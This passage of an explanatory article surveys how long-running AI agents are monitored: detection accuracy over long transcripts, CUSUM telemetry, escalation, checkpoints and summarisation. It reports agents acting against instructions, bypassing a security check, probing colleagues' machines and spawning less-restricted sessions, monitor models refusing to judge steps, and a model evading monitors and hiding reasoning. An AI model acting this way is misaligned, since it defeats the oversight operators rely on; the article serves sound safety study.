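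Xu measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean sessions approved. Guessing gives 50%. As the sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 percentage points, falling from nearly perfect to barely better than chance. The other five models stayed level or improved by up to 9 points, and the short-session results did not predict which two would fail.

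None of the seven results showed a monitor getting gradually worse with length, although averaging them would suggest that. Xu's sessions were synthetic, the models were old, and 64 turns is short compared with an overnight job. But a company could run a similar check on its own monitor by hiding known harmful actions at various points in its long transcripts.

A monitor can also fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a leaked value looks exactly like the customer's own data, a single transcript contains no evidence of the leak. Xu states the general limit as

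balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the transcripts of clean and leaking runs are. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. When Xu set it to 0, the monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3% on average at every length from 2 to 64 turns, and no better model could have done more than guess.

At the other extreme, the leak was obvious, as when the assistant gave a blood type as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but nine language models averaged only 60.9%. Adding one sentence telling the monitor to check whether the value suited the field raised the average of seven of those models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The engineer with the migration could similarly tell her monitor to check which database each test connects to, since a general request to look for harmful behaviour doesn't specify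 that check.

### Do real long runs cause the same problem?

Martin and Roger made their long transcripts by joining unrelated sessions, whereas in a real run the harmless work usually concerns the same project as the harmful action. In the joined transcripts, the firewall attack might stand out more because it comes from a different project, or the change of subject might confuse the monitor. A real agent might also explain at length what it is doing, or leave related evidence in several places.

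The harm in Martin and Roger's tests was confined to a short stretch of each transcript. They expect that harm spread over many steps could be even harder to detect, but they didn't test this. The split payments in Yang and colleagues' experiment are a small example of spread-out harm, and the standard monitor's suspicion gap collapsed on those too.

Research on ordinary mistakes provides some evidence from runs that researchers didn't pad. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that on the longest quarter of the transcripts in each of its datasets, models' ability to find the first error declined more than their ability to judge individual steps. Gemini got much worse on these transcripts without extended reasoning but stayed fairly stable with it, which fits Martin and Roger's results.

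Using the model GLM-5.2, the method in *DeFA* (2026) found the exact step that caused a failure in 45.8% of transcripts with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because a longer transcript has more steps to choose from. The method still did far better than chance in the longer group, where a random guess would be right about 1% to 3% of the time.

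*Who Broke the System?* (2026) used a small model, Qwen-7B, to look for failures in transcripts and found no clear relationship between length and accuracy on one dataset. On another, the exact step where a failure occurred was especially hard to find in very long transcripts. We can't infer much about overnight runs from the first dataset, because some of its longest transcripts were just over 2,000 tokens.

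A better test may come from Traverse, a collection of 1,423 real agent transcripts that *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduced in September. It covers software engineering, computer use and science, and people verified where the agent first went wrong in the 885 failed runs. The first mistakes occur at different points, so a model can't do well by always guessing the same position. These mistakes are unintentional, though, and a model that finds them might still miss deliberate harm that an agent tried to hide.

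In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found in November that hidden side-tasks generally became easier for a monitor to notice as agents' runs got longer. This need not conflict with Martin and Roger's results. Yong and colleagues' monitor read the agent's chain of thought, and they measured recall only on runs in which the agent completed the side-task. A side-task with more steps usually requires more reasoning, so the longer runs probably contained more evidence, whereas padding adds text without adding evidence. In the same run, an agent could reveal more of its plan while the growing transcript makes each clue easier to miss.

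### Newer monitors

All three of Martin and Roger's monitors now have successors, but there doesn't seem to be a published test of the newer models on transcripts of similar length. The successors may well do better, particularly if developers have trained them for long runs.

Newer models can have other problems as monitors. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to rate how suspicious the steps of two agents in SHADE-Arena were, but the model refused to rate some of the steps. When the study treated a refusal as a sign that nothing was wrong, the model was no better than chance at ranking harmful behaviour above harmless behaviour. GPT-6.1 Sol often gave the maximum score of 100, and for some agents no threshold could keep its false positive rate low.

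In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any of the split payments in transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens, and still refused 87% of the time in the longest transcripts. An operator can treat each refusal as a reason for suspicion, an approach that *Telling FIBS* also tested, but someone then has to review the steps the monitor refused to judge.

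## How can a run be watched and stopped while it is under way?

Most controls on agents work one action at a time, with a program or a person allowing or blocking each command before it runs. This is enough when a single action does the harm, such as deleting a database. In a long run, though, several actions that are each acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved.

In the invented migration excerpt, the agent copied one settings file over another and then ran the tests. An agent that converts a codebase has to be able to do both. If the copied settings pointed to the customer database, the two steps together broke the engineer's instruction, yet a check on each step alone would have passed them. A stricter check on each step doesn't help, because any such rule that allows both copying files and running tests allows every sequence of the two. To stop this sequence, the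 rule would have to forbid one of the two actions everywhere, and the migration couldn't continue.

A trajectory-level monitor evaluates the sequence of actions so far, so its assessment of a test run can depend on which settings the agent copied earlier. But the monitor has more to read, and models miss more as transcripts grow.

Some patterns are simple enough to track without rereading the whole run. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, assigned to compile public figures on medical spending, was denied access to the Australian Medicare website and then tried another route. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat a refusal followed by a new attempt as a red flag. A short program could count such retries across a whole run. Arora also expects current monitors to miss slow, persistent attempts, coordination visible only across a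 group of agents, agents that edit their own logs, and permitted tools used for unintended purposes.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI gave the fullest public account of a company changing from step-level to trajectory-level monitoring. The model involved was an internal one built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI let staff use the model on a limited scale, under monitoring.

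The model then did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. This was the model that submitted its contest entry to GitHub against instructions and tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. In the second case, it got past a security check through steps that could each look acceptable. It openly stated what it was doing in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning, so a monitor reading them during the run would have had a good chance of noticing.

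OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer, gave users a better view of what a session had done, and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

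An earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed coding agents' interactions within 30 minutes of completion, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026). It flagged everything that employees had reported through formal channels, but a review after completion comes too late to stop a run. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, complains that OpenAI never explains why its previous system caught the July problems only after the fact. The review delay is one possible reason, though OpenAI doesn't say which system was monitoring the model.

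To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model started another agent session with looser restrictions than the job required. In another, it explored other machines belonging to its user without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some belonging to colleagues. In a third, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, and the severity was low partly because the command happened to time out.

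OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that a replayed run doesn't always repeat the original misbehaviour, because models behave randomly and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. The replayed situations also came from known failures, which OpenAI had used to design the safeguards. The replay is therefore a reasonable check that the same problems won't recur, but weak evidence about new ones.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of replayed situations, the share of misaligned actions caught before and after, the number of harmless sessions paused, or the time between a bad action and the pause. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from 2 catches in 20 to 12, or from 10 to 19. OpenAI calls the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which were presumably frequent enough to be a nuisance.

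thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but objects that the monitor catches attempts without removing the model's motive to make them. A more capable model would presumably find ways that the monitor doesn't recognise. OpenAI partly agrees. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes preparations for its model GPT-6 Astra, states that monitoring can't replace good alignment as capabilities increase. thezvi also notes that seeing no "serious" circumvention since the model's return leaves room for less serious ones. It leaves room for unseen ones too.

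### Detecting unusual behaviour from telemetry

Having a large model read the whole run at every step takes a lot of compute. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a method that needs much less on 2,823 agent runs. Its main monitor checks whether the agent is still behaving as it does in runs that go well, without analyzing the task itself.

The basic version turns each step into 43 numbers, called telemetry. Most are a compressed representation of the step's text. The others record how uncertain the model was about its words, which tool it used, how long the step took, how much output it produced and whether there was an error. A small program, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. During a new run, it compares each prediction with the actual numbers. The step's surprise score is the size of the error relative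 to the usual error. Training the program takes 1.7 seconds, and measuring and scoring a step takes less than a millisecond.

Healthy agents sometimes do odd things, so one surprising step means little. Dubey's monitor therefore accumulates the scores with a rule called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the score at step t, scaled so that healthy steps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. S starts at zero, and the rule subtracts an allowance k at every step and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Because S can't fall below zero, a long healthy stretch doesn't build up a negative total that could hide later trouble.

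Suppose something goes wrong at step 501 and the average score rises from 0 to 1 for the rest of the run. With k = 0.5, S rises by about 0.5 per step, so with h = 4 the alarm comes after about eight steps. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| Step | Score x_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 502 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 503 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 504 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 505 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
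| 506 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 507 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 508 | 0.8 | 4.0 (alarm) |

None of these scores is unusual on its own. If healthy scores follow a bell curve, about one healthy step in 12 would score above 1.4, the highest value in the table. A rule that raised an alarm only when a single score exceeded 3 would not have raised one at any point.

### What telemetry catches and misses

Dubey deliberately caused failures in many of the runs and so knew when each of those failures began. The main monitor's catch rate varied widely between sets of runs.

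| Failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100% |
| The agent's goal changes abruptly | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor is better at detecting changes in what the agent does than errors in what it reads or writes. On a separate public collection of unsafe runs, it caught 51% of those in which the agent used excessive privileges but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. Dubey roughly doubled detection of corrupted content by adding measurements such as how well a tool's result matched the query. Telemetry still can't reveal a plausible but wrong number, because the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

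Every version of the monitor that scored steps by surprise also missed slow drift. CUSUM is designed to add up small changes, but a shift smaller than k never accumulates. If the average score rises to 0.4 and k is 0.5, S tends to fall by 0.1 per step. The predictor also works from recent steps, so a gradual change of direction produces little surprise because each step resembles the one before. Only a measure of the run's consistency with itself detected slow drift, and only weakly. Şenol's attempts to find early warnings of falling accuracy failed in a similar way.

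The monitor also has to be calibrated on runs from the same model and setup that it will watch. When Dubey calibrated it on runs by one small model and applied it to another, it did little better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Calibrating it on the second model's own runs fixed this. A company that changes its agent's model would have to collect new healthy runs and have someone confirm that they were healthy.

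Longer runs should suit this method, because evidence has time to accumulate. On another project's public transcripts, the monitor caught 4.8% of failures with a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, which is about what random alarms would achieve. Most of those failures ended the run within three steps. Among the few followed by at least nine more steps, the monitor caught 51%. A failure at 9 p.m. in the overnight migration would leave hundreds of steps in which to detect it. But Dubey used small or inexpensive models on fairly short tasks, so nobody knows yet how the method performs over 1,000 steps of varied work, where healthy behaviour changes from hour to hour.

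Simple checks on the work did better than the telemetry monitor where they could be used. For tasks that required the agent to add up figures, Dubey wrote one program that recalculated the total from the tool results and another that confirmed the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 correct runs. The telemetry monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of the correct runs. On 120 later runs, the checks caught 93% of failures and again flagged no correct runs. These checks work because the programmer knows in advance what conditions a correct answer must meet, as with the migration's tests. They would not show whether the agent used the customer database while doing the work.

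### How false alarms accumulate

A false positive rate that sounds negligible for one step becomes a problem over a long run. If each check has a chance q of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, a run with 2,000 checks has an 86% chance of at least one false alarm, and two false alarms on average. To keep that chance at 5%, the rate per step would have to fall to about one in 39,000. In practice, false alarms cluster, because harmless behavior that triggers one is likely to recur and trigger another. Fewer runs would then have false alarms, but the affected runs might have a dozen each.

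Commercial monitors can also raise false alarms over a long run. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a real-time monitor for coding agents. By the company's own figures, it catches 93% of high-severity failures, flags less than 1% of harmless tool calls, and adds 3% to 5% to the agent's cost. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the migration's 1,000 calls would still produce about five false alarms overnight.

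CUSUM has this problem too. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 340 healthy steps, or three during the migration. Raising h to 8 reduces this to about one every 19,000 steps, but detecting a shift of 1 then takes about 16 steps instead of about eight. The longer delay is worthwhile in a run of 1,000 steps, unless one of the extra eight steps can't be undone.

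Dubey takes the highest value that S reaches in each healthy run and chooses a threshold that few of those runs exceed, which avoids setting a rate per step. The threshold applies to the whole run. Longer runs have more chances to reach a high value, so a company that set the threshold using half-hour jobs would get far more false alarms on overnight ones.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an interruption costs. If C is the cost of an unnecessary pause, L is the loss that a justified pause prevents, and p is the share of alarms that are real, pausing is worthwhile when

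p > C / (C + L)

Suppose pausing a run at 2 a.m. wastes five hours and costs the company $500, while the accident it might prevent would cost $50,000. Pausing pays if more than 1% of alarms are real. This assumes that the person who answers the alarm can tell a real one from a false one, which becomes less likely after 50 false ones.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned users that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface (the API) stops.

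### Escalating from a cheap check to a costly one

Two-stage monitoring can reduce false alarms without operators paying for a large model at every step. A cheap filter checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable monitor. Apollo's Watcher works this way. It sends suspicious activity to a stronger model and then asks a person to approve or reject the action, according to *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Inc. Russia reports that Watcher can also block an action automatically.

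Suppose the filter catches 90% of bad steps and flags 2% of harmless ones. The stronger model confirms 90% of the real problems it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless steps. In a run of 2,000 harmless steps, the stronger model examines only about 40. If the two stages make independent errors, the false positive rate is 2% × 1% = 0.02% per step, which gives a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in the run. However, recall falls to 90% × 90% = 81%, because the stronger model never receives the bad steps that the filter misses and confirms only 90% of the rest.

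The result depends heavily on how good the second-stage judge is. Dubey first simulated escalation with a judge assumed to catch 90% of failures, and escalation found about 82% of what judging every step would have found. A real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught only 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. Escalation then found 43%, though it still used only 6% of the calls to the judge. In the illustration above, a judge like this would reduce recall to about 50% and bring the false positive rate back to 0.1% per step.

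In Dubey's measurements, the judge caught every abrupt change of goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted content, while the telemetry monitor caught all the corrupted cases on the same set of runs. These results also suggest that an operator could make better use of the judge by having it examine some steps at random or at fixed intervals, as well as those the filter flags, so that it can catch problems the filter misses.

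A short automatic pause makes the first stage less disruptive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one for detecting misuse in high-risk settings. Small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity, and if they find a worrying pattern, the system holds back the output while a second check examines it. If that check finds the content harmless, the output resumes. A delay of a few seconds barely slows a long run and is much less disruptive than waking the engineer.

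### Pausing, checkpoints and rollback

A monitor can check an action before it runs or work alongside the agent. Watcher checks a coding agent's next action first, so it can stop that action. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra works alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation when it finds a potentially serious problem, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it does. This delay hardly matters for gradual problems. The migration makes about one call every 47 seconds, so a monitor that took 30 seconds would usually finish before the next call. But it would be too late to stop a call that emailed every customer.

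To stop a run, the monitor also has to know which actions belong to it. Some requests through OpenAI's API carry no lasting identifier for the conversation. The monitor can read each of these requests and send an alert, but it can't connect them into a trajectory or pause the run automatically. A company that builds its own agent on such requests would have to add the linking and pausing itself.

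Stopping the model may not stop the work, because subagents and scripts that the agent started in the background can carry on. A safe pause lets the current operation finish if halting it would leave a database half changed. It then stops the subagents and background programs, withdraws the agent's access and saves the state of the run.

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* describes one way to resume a run. The program around the agent records the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a failure, it runs again, skips the completed steps and rebuilds its state from the record. If the program crashes after placing an order but before recording it, it may order the same parts again. Giving each order a unique number lets the supplier recognise the duplicate. The agent should also recheck its facts when it resumes, since a supplier may have changed its price or the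 engineer may have edited a file during the pause.

Planned checkpoints reduce how much work is lost to a mistake. The engineer could have the agent save a complete copy of the code after each folder and wait for the tests to pass before starting the next. If it saved a copy every 100 calls and a monitor caught an error at once, going back would lose 50 calls on average. She should keep all the copies, because a mistake made at 9 p.m. and found later is also in the midnight copy, and undoing it requires an older one. The agent's context has to go back to the same point as the code, or the agent will continue as if the discarded work still existed.

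Rollback can also rescue a run automatically. Dubey took 55 runs with wrong answers, returned each to its last step of gathering facts and let the agent continue from there. Retrying alone fixed 16%. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the right answer, fixed 45%. Across all 120 runs in the test, this second method raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and broke no correct runs. Supplying the calculated values as well fixed only 36%, so the benefit didn't come from giving the agent the answer. Retrying didn't help when the tool itself was broken, because the agent fetched the same bad result.

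Restoring the saved copy cannot undo an email, a payment or a data leak, so these actions need a check beforehand. If the migration matched Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, about eight of its 1,000 calls would need approval. At 15 seconds each, those would take two minutes of the engineer's time, compared with four hours to approve every call. The program could hold the eight calls until morning while the agent worked on something else. This only works if the program recognises irreversible calls, so it is safest to list the permitted kinds of outside contact and hold any other kind.

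Budgets are cruder but don't depend on detecting anything. An operator can limit a run's tokens, hours, spending, number of subagents or repeated attempts at a blocked action. In Dubey's test of looping agents, an automatic cut-off ended all five runs after 10 steps instead of the 30 they would otherwise have reached. A tight budget will also stop some good runs just before they finish, but this loses less work if the last checkpoint is recent.

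### AI monitors or network logs?

Some technologists think companies rely too much on using one model to watch another. Inc. Russia reports that Simon Willison, a technology blogger who has followed this year's agent incidents, told an interviewer that a harmful model might suspect another model was watching and try to deceive it, and that elements of this had already happened. He prefers detailed logs of network activity and conventional tools for analysing them, and thinks that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its network closely enough. Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, thinks the problem is not fundamentally new and would apply the same principles to agents' network access as to human users'.

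Their case is strong where the boundary is clear. If the migration's test machine has no network route to the customer database, the agent can't reach the database through any ordinary mistake, whatever it writes in its transcript. A network log kept elsewhere will show every attempted connection. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who studies models' internal workings, credits standard security monitoring with catching an agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

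Network logs are much less useful when the agent misuses its legitimate access. If the migration agent needs the staging database for its tests, nobody can tell from a log of connections whether a test used the wrong records or whether the agent misread one of the framework's rules. Catching these errors means comparing the agent's actions with the request, which at this volume will usually take a model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of three outside investigators of the July incident at Hugging Face, said the amount of data made it impossible to work out what had happened without AI. But he was describing an investigation after the event. A firewall rule or a simple search of network logs can work during a run at almost any volume.

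Both approaches also require someone to decide beforehand what the agent may do. Arora calls this the delegated-autonomy boundary and told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". For example, an engineer can't write the firewall rule or instruct the monitor without first deciding whether the agent may use the staging database.

Few people in the dispute seem to want only access limits or only AI monitors. Apollo, for example, launched its monitor in partnership with Tailscale, according to Apollo Research's *Introducing Watcher for AI Oversight*. When a mistake would be serious, access limits seem the better choice for anything an operator can forbid in advance, because they avoid the drop in recall that monitors have as a run gets longer. AI monitors would then handle the harder judgments, where their errors matter less.

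### When the chain of thought reveals less

AI monitors have one advantage over network logs, though it may be shrinking: they can read the agent's reasoning. Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, called this reasoning the most reliable sign of a problem and compared it to malware that announces itself, Inc. Russia reports.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, reveals less about misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors given only the reasoning were worse at detecting misbehaviour in Astra than in Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and monitors given both the reasoning and the actions were generally worse too. Monitors given only the actions were better at detecting it in Astra, although in one test this was because Astra hid its violation less skilfully.

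Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning. What it wrote was often short or empty and left out the evidence the monitor needed, and the gap mostly closed when the reasoning was longer. Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning. In a long run, a complicated scheme might therefore still show up in its reasoning, while a brief harmful action that needs no planning, such as copying the wrong settings file, could go unexplained.

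Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model that can follow such instructions might be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and avoid detection, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. It almost never evaded a monitor that saw the full trajectory and was set to flag very readily, but that setting would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

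OpenAI released Astra anyway, with monitoring of nearly all its tool use, because most of the evasion occurred under instruction and because Astra otherwise complies with restrictions better. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but if Astra is harder to monitor, some of the difference could be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

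Outside reactions were more pessimistic. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a LessWrong post, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job companies now give it. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says experts feared that other companies would copy Astra's architecture and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

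*ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* reports that some developers deliberately make the reasoning summaries they show customers less clear, to keep competitors from training their own models on them. A company that buys access to such a model may therefore have to monitor its agent using only the agent's actions and a vague account of its reasons.

One alternative is to read the model's internal activity directly. In tests described in *Rogue AI agents*, small classifiers predicted with about 90% accuracy how risky a tool call was, just before the agent made it. The post cautions that the classifiers may partly be picking up evidence already in the text, and only someone with access to the model's internals can use them. OpenAI is also investigating such methods. It says it won't accept further losses in monitorability beyond a limit, which it hasn't published, without new ways to show that its models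 are aligned.

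## Can a long run be summarised without losing what matters?

When the engineer returns at 7 a.m., a monitor's alerts will cover only the moments it flagged as suspicious. A summary could include the rest of the night, but its writer has to decide what to leave out, and the details that matter in a long run often look unimportant when they occur.

### Summarising the summaries

Hierarchical summarisation condenses a record that is too long for one model to read well. A program splits the transcript into parts, a model summarises each part, and a model then summarises the summaries. If the summaries are still too long to read together, the program adds another level.

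Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer in October 2024, and then used the method to look for misuse. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single request doesn't show which.

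At the first level, a model reduced each interaction, which could contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. The summary covered the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the language used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window, so a model could write a report on one user's activity as a whole, with citations to representative interactions. Its instructions were to flag a list of known harms and anything else that was overtly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't cover.

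Anthropic staff compared first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. If those rates applied to a run split into 100 parts, about four summaries would be seriously inaccurate and about two would leave out something important.

Sumers and colleagues describe the second level as harder to measure. A reviewer read the report on a user and, if it seemed to show a violation, opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. They write that the reports proved highly reliable in practice. But this procedure mainly tests whether reported problems are real, because the reviewer had no reason to look further if a report left out a user's harmful activity.

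One user's many interactions also differ from one agent's long run. Each interaction has its own request and result, so a model can largely understand it without seeing the others. A program that splits a run every 50,000 tokens will often cut a job partway through and separate a mistake from its consequences.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later adapted the method to records of agents in training, to suggest hypotheses about how their behaviour changed. A model shortened each record from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed the summaries in batches of 36. Losing a detail does little harm there because other records may show the same pattern, but in an audit of a single run, that detail may be the only evidence.

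### How much survives two levels?

As an illustration, suppose a program splits a run of 5 million tokens into 100 parts.

| Level | Number of texts | Tokens in each | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 100 | 50,000 | 263 hours |
| Part summaries | 100 | 500 | 2.6 hours |
| Final report | 1 | 2,000 | 6 minutes |

If each of the two levels of summary keeps a relevant detail with probability 0.9, the final report includes it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the reviewer needs two such details to understand a problem, and they survive independently, the report includes both only 66% of the time. She can avoid the loss at the second level by reading the 100 part summaries herself, which takes a morning but seems worthwhile for a high-stakes run.

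A rate of 0.9 is probably too high for a detail that doesn't stand out. At 2,000 tokens per tool call, each part contains 25 calls, and its summary has 20 tokens per call. The final report then has 20 tokens, or about 15 words, for each part. The report can't mention most of what happened, so the model has to choose what to include by importance.

An event's importance can depend on another part of the run, so summarising each part separately can lose the same distant links as monitoring in separate windows. In the migration, the agent may have opened the settings file 400 calls, or 16 parts, before copying it. The model summarising the earlier part has no record of the copying, and the model summarising the later part has no record of the file's contents. If each summary has an independent 30% chance of mentioning its event, both the opening and the copying reach the second level 9% of the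 time.

Giving each summariser an account of what came before would help it identify such connections. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, describes systems that read 5,000 tokens at a time together with the summary so far, then write an updated summary. But each update can drop something. In a run of 100 parts, a detail from the first part has to survive 99 updates, whereas a hierarchical summary would put it through only two rounds of summarising. Even with a 99% chance of surviving each update, the detail would reach the final summary only 37% of the time.

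Instructions to the summariser can prevent some losses. The prompt in *MESA* (2026), which builds memories for agents, requires the model to copy commands, file paths, numbers and error messages word for word. The command that copied the settings file would appear in full rather than as "adjusted the test configuration". *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) has its summariser fill in four fields: the task's goal, the context the agent explored, the edits it made and an overview of its path. The summariser must describe observable actions without inferring whether they were correct. Under that rule, it should write "214 passed, 3 skipped" where the agent wrote "all tests pass". Neither prompt was designed for oversight, and a summariser that follows both rules can still omit the command.

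### Keeping a ledger

A ledger records facts and commitments as separate entries, each with its source, instead of turning them into a narrative. In this invented ledger for the migration, we assume that the staging settings pointed to the customer database.

| Call | Kind | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commitment | Leave the customer database alone |
| 212 | Fact | config/staging.yml connects to the customer database |
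| 612 | Change | cp config/staging.yml config/test.yml |
| 613 | Result | 214 passed, 3 skipped |

A reviewer could find the problem here in seconds, but the second entry exists only if someone decided beforehand that the ledger should record every database address. A ledger that records everything soon becomes too long. If each of the 2,500 calls in a 5-million-token run added a 30-token entry, the ledger would contain 75,000 tokens, more than all the part summaries together.

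The two-stage monitor that Yang and colleagues tested on bank transfers is a ledger of this sort, although the first model writes it in one pass over the finished transcript and doesn't keep it up to date during the run. They planted four kinds of violation:

- The agent paid an address one letter away from the right one.
- It had to pay whoever held a certain role and paid someone else.
- It split a prohibited payment of $9,500 into three of $3,100.
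- The user had allowed payments only for a resort, and it paid from the dining budget.

For the first kind, the ledger records the payment the user requested and the exact address in the tool call. For the second, it records the role, who holds it and who received the money.

With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a suspicion gap of more than 1.5 out of a possible 4 on most violations, which looks impressive for a summarisation method. The second model saw only the ledger but reached better verdicts than a monitor that read the whole transcript.

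But the comparison isn't quite fair to the ordinary monitor. For three of the four violations, the first model was told exactly what to check and was asked for a pass or fail verdict. The second model's instructions associated a pass with a score of 1 and a fail with 4 or 5, so the first model had already done much of the judging. The ordinary monitor received only general instructions, which said that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious. Some of the gain must come from telling a model what to look for. The method was weaker on the split payments, the only violation whose ledger came without a verdict.

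The test was also narrow. It covered one task and four violations that the designers knew in advance, and its longest transcripts were about as long as a single part of the 5-million-token run. It shows that a targeted extract can preserve the evidence for a known question, but it is much harder to write a ledger that will be useful for questions nobody has thought of yet.

### Deciding first what would count as evidence

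If a summary works best when its writer knows the question, it makes sense to choose the question before summarising. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a keynote at a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method called Automated Information Triage. It is meant for evaluations in which an agent runs for so long that experts can't read the transcripts consistently.

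Experts first define the claim the evaluation should test, the criteria for success, the milestones, the files to examine and the rubric for reviewers. Scanners then search the transcript for relevant events, other tools analyse the files the agent produced, and a language model adds its judgments. The reviewer receives a narrative of the run, its key decision points and evidence linked to the source.

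For the migration, the claim might be that the agent converted the code without touching customer data. The milestones would be the converted folders, and a scanner could collect every change to a settings file and every test that the agent skipped or disabled. The engineer would get perhaps 30 passages to read. Because she chose the criteria before seeing the run, she would be less likely to excuse whatever the agent did. But a scanner for settings files won't detect an email to a supplier, so the method needs something like Anthropic's instruction to flag harms outside the list.

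There is little evidence yet that the method works. The abstract draws on one case study, in AI research and development, and gives no figures for accuracy or time saved. It leaves open whether the signals are valid, whether they apply to other tasks, and at what point helping a reviewer becomes making the judgement for her.

*Transect* (2026), which also turns long evaluation transcripts into reports with links to the source, acknowledges the same gap. Its case study found that an agent began with a long stretch of operational work and generated few hypotheses, but the paper doesn't claim to have established the agent's research ability or the validity of the labels a model assigned. For that, it recommends comparing the labels with independent expert annotations. It also warns that using language models for the analysis gives researchers many choices that could affect the result.

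### The agent's account of its own work

The easiest summary to get is the one the agent writes. Most agents finish with a report, and many keep progress notes for later sessions. These notes can record why the agent did something, which a list of commands doesn't show. They can also preserve facts that compaction removes from the agent's context. For example, a note made during the run that three tests still need attention gives a reviewer a lead even if the final report omits them.

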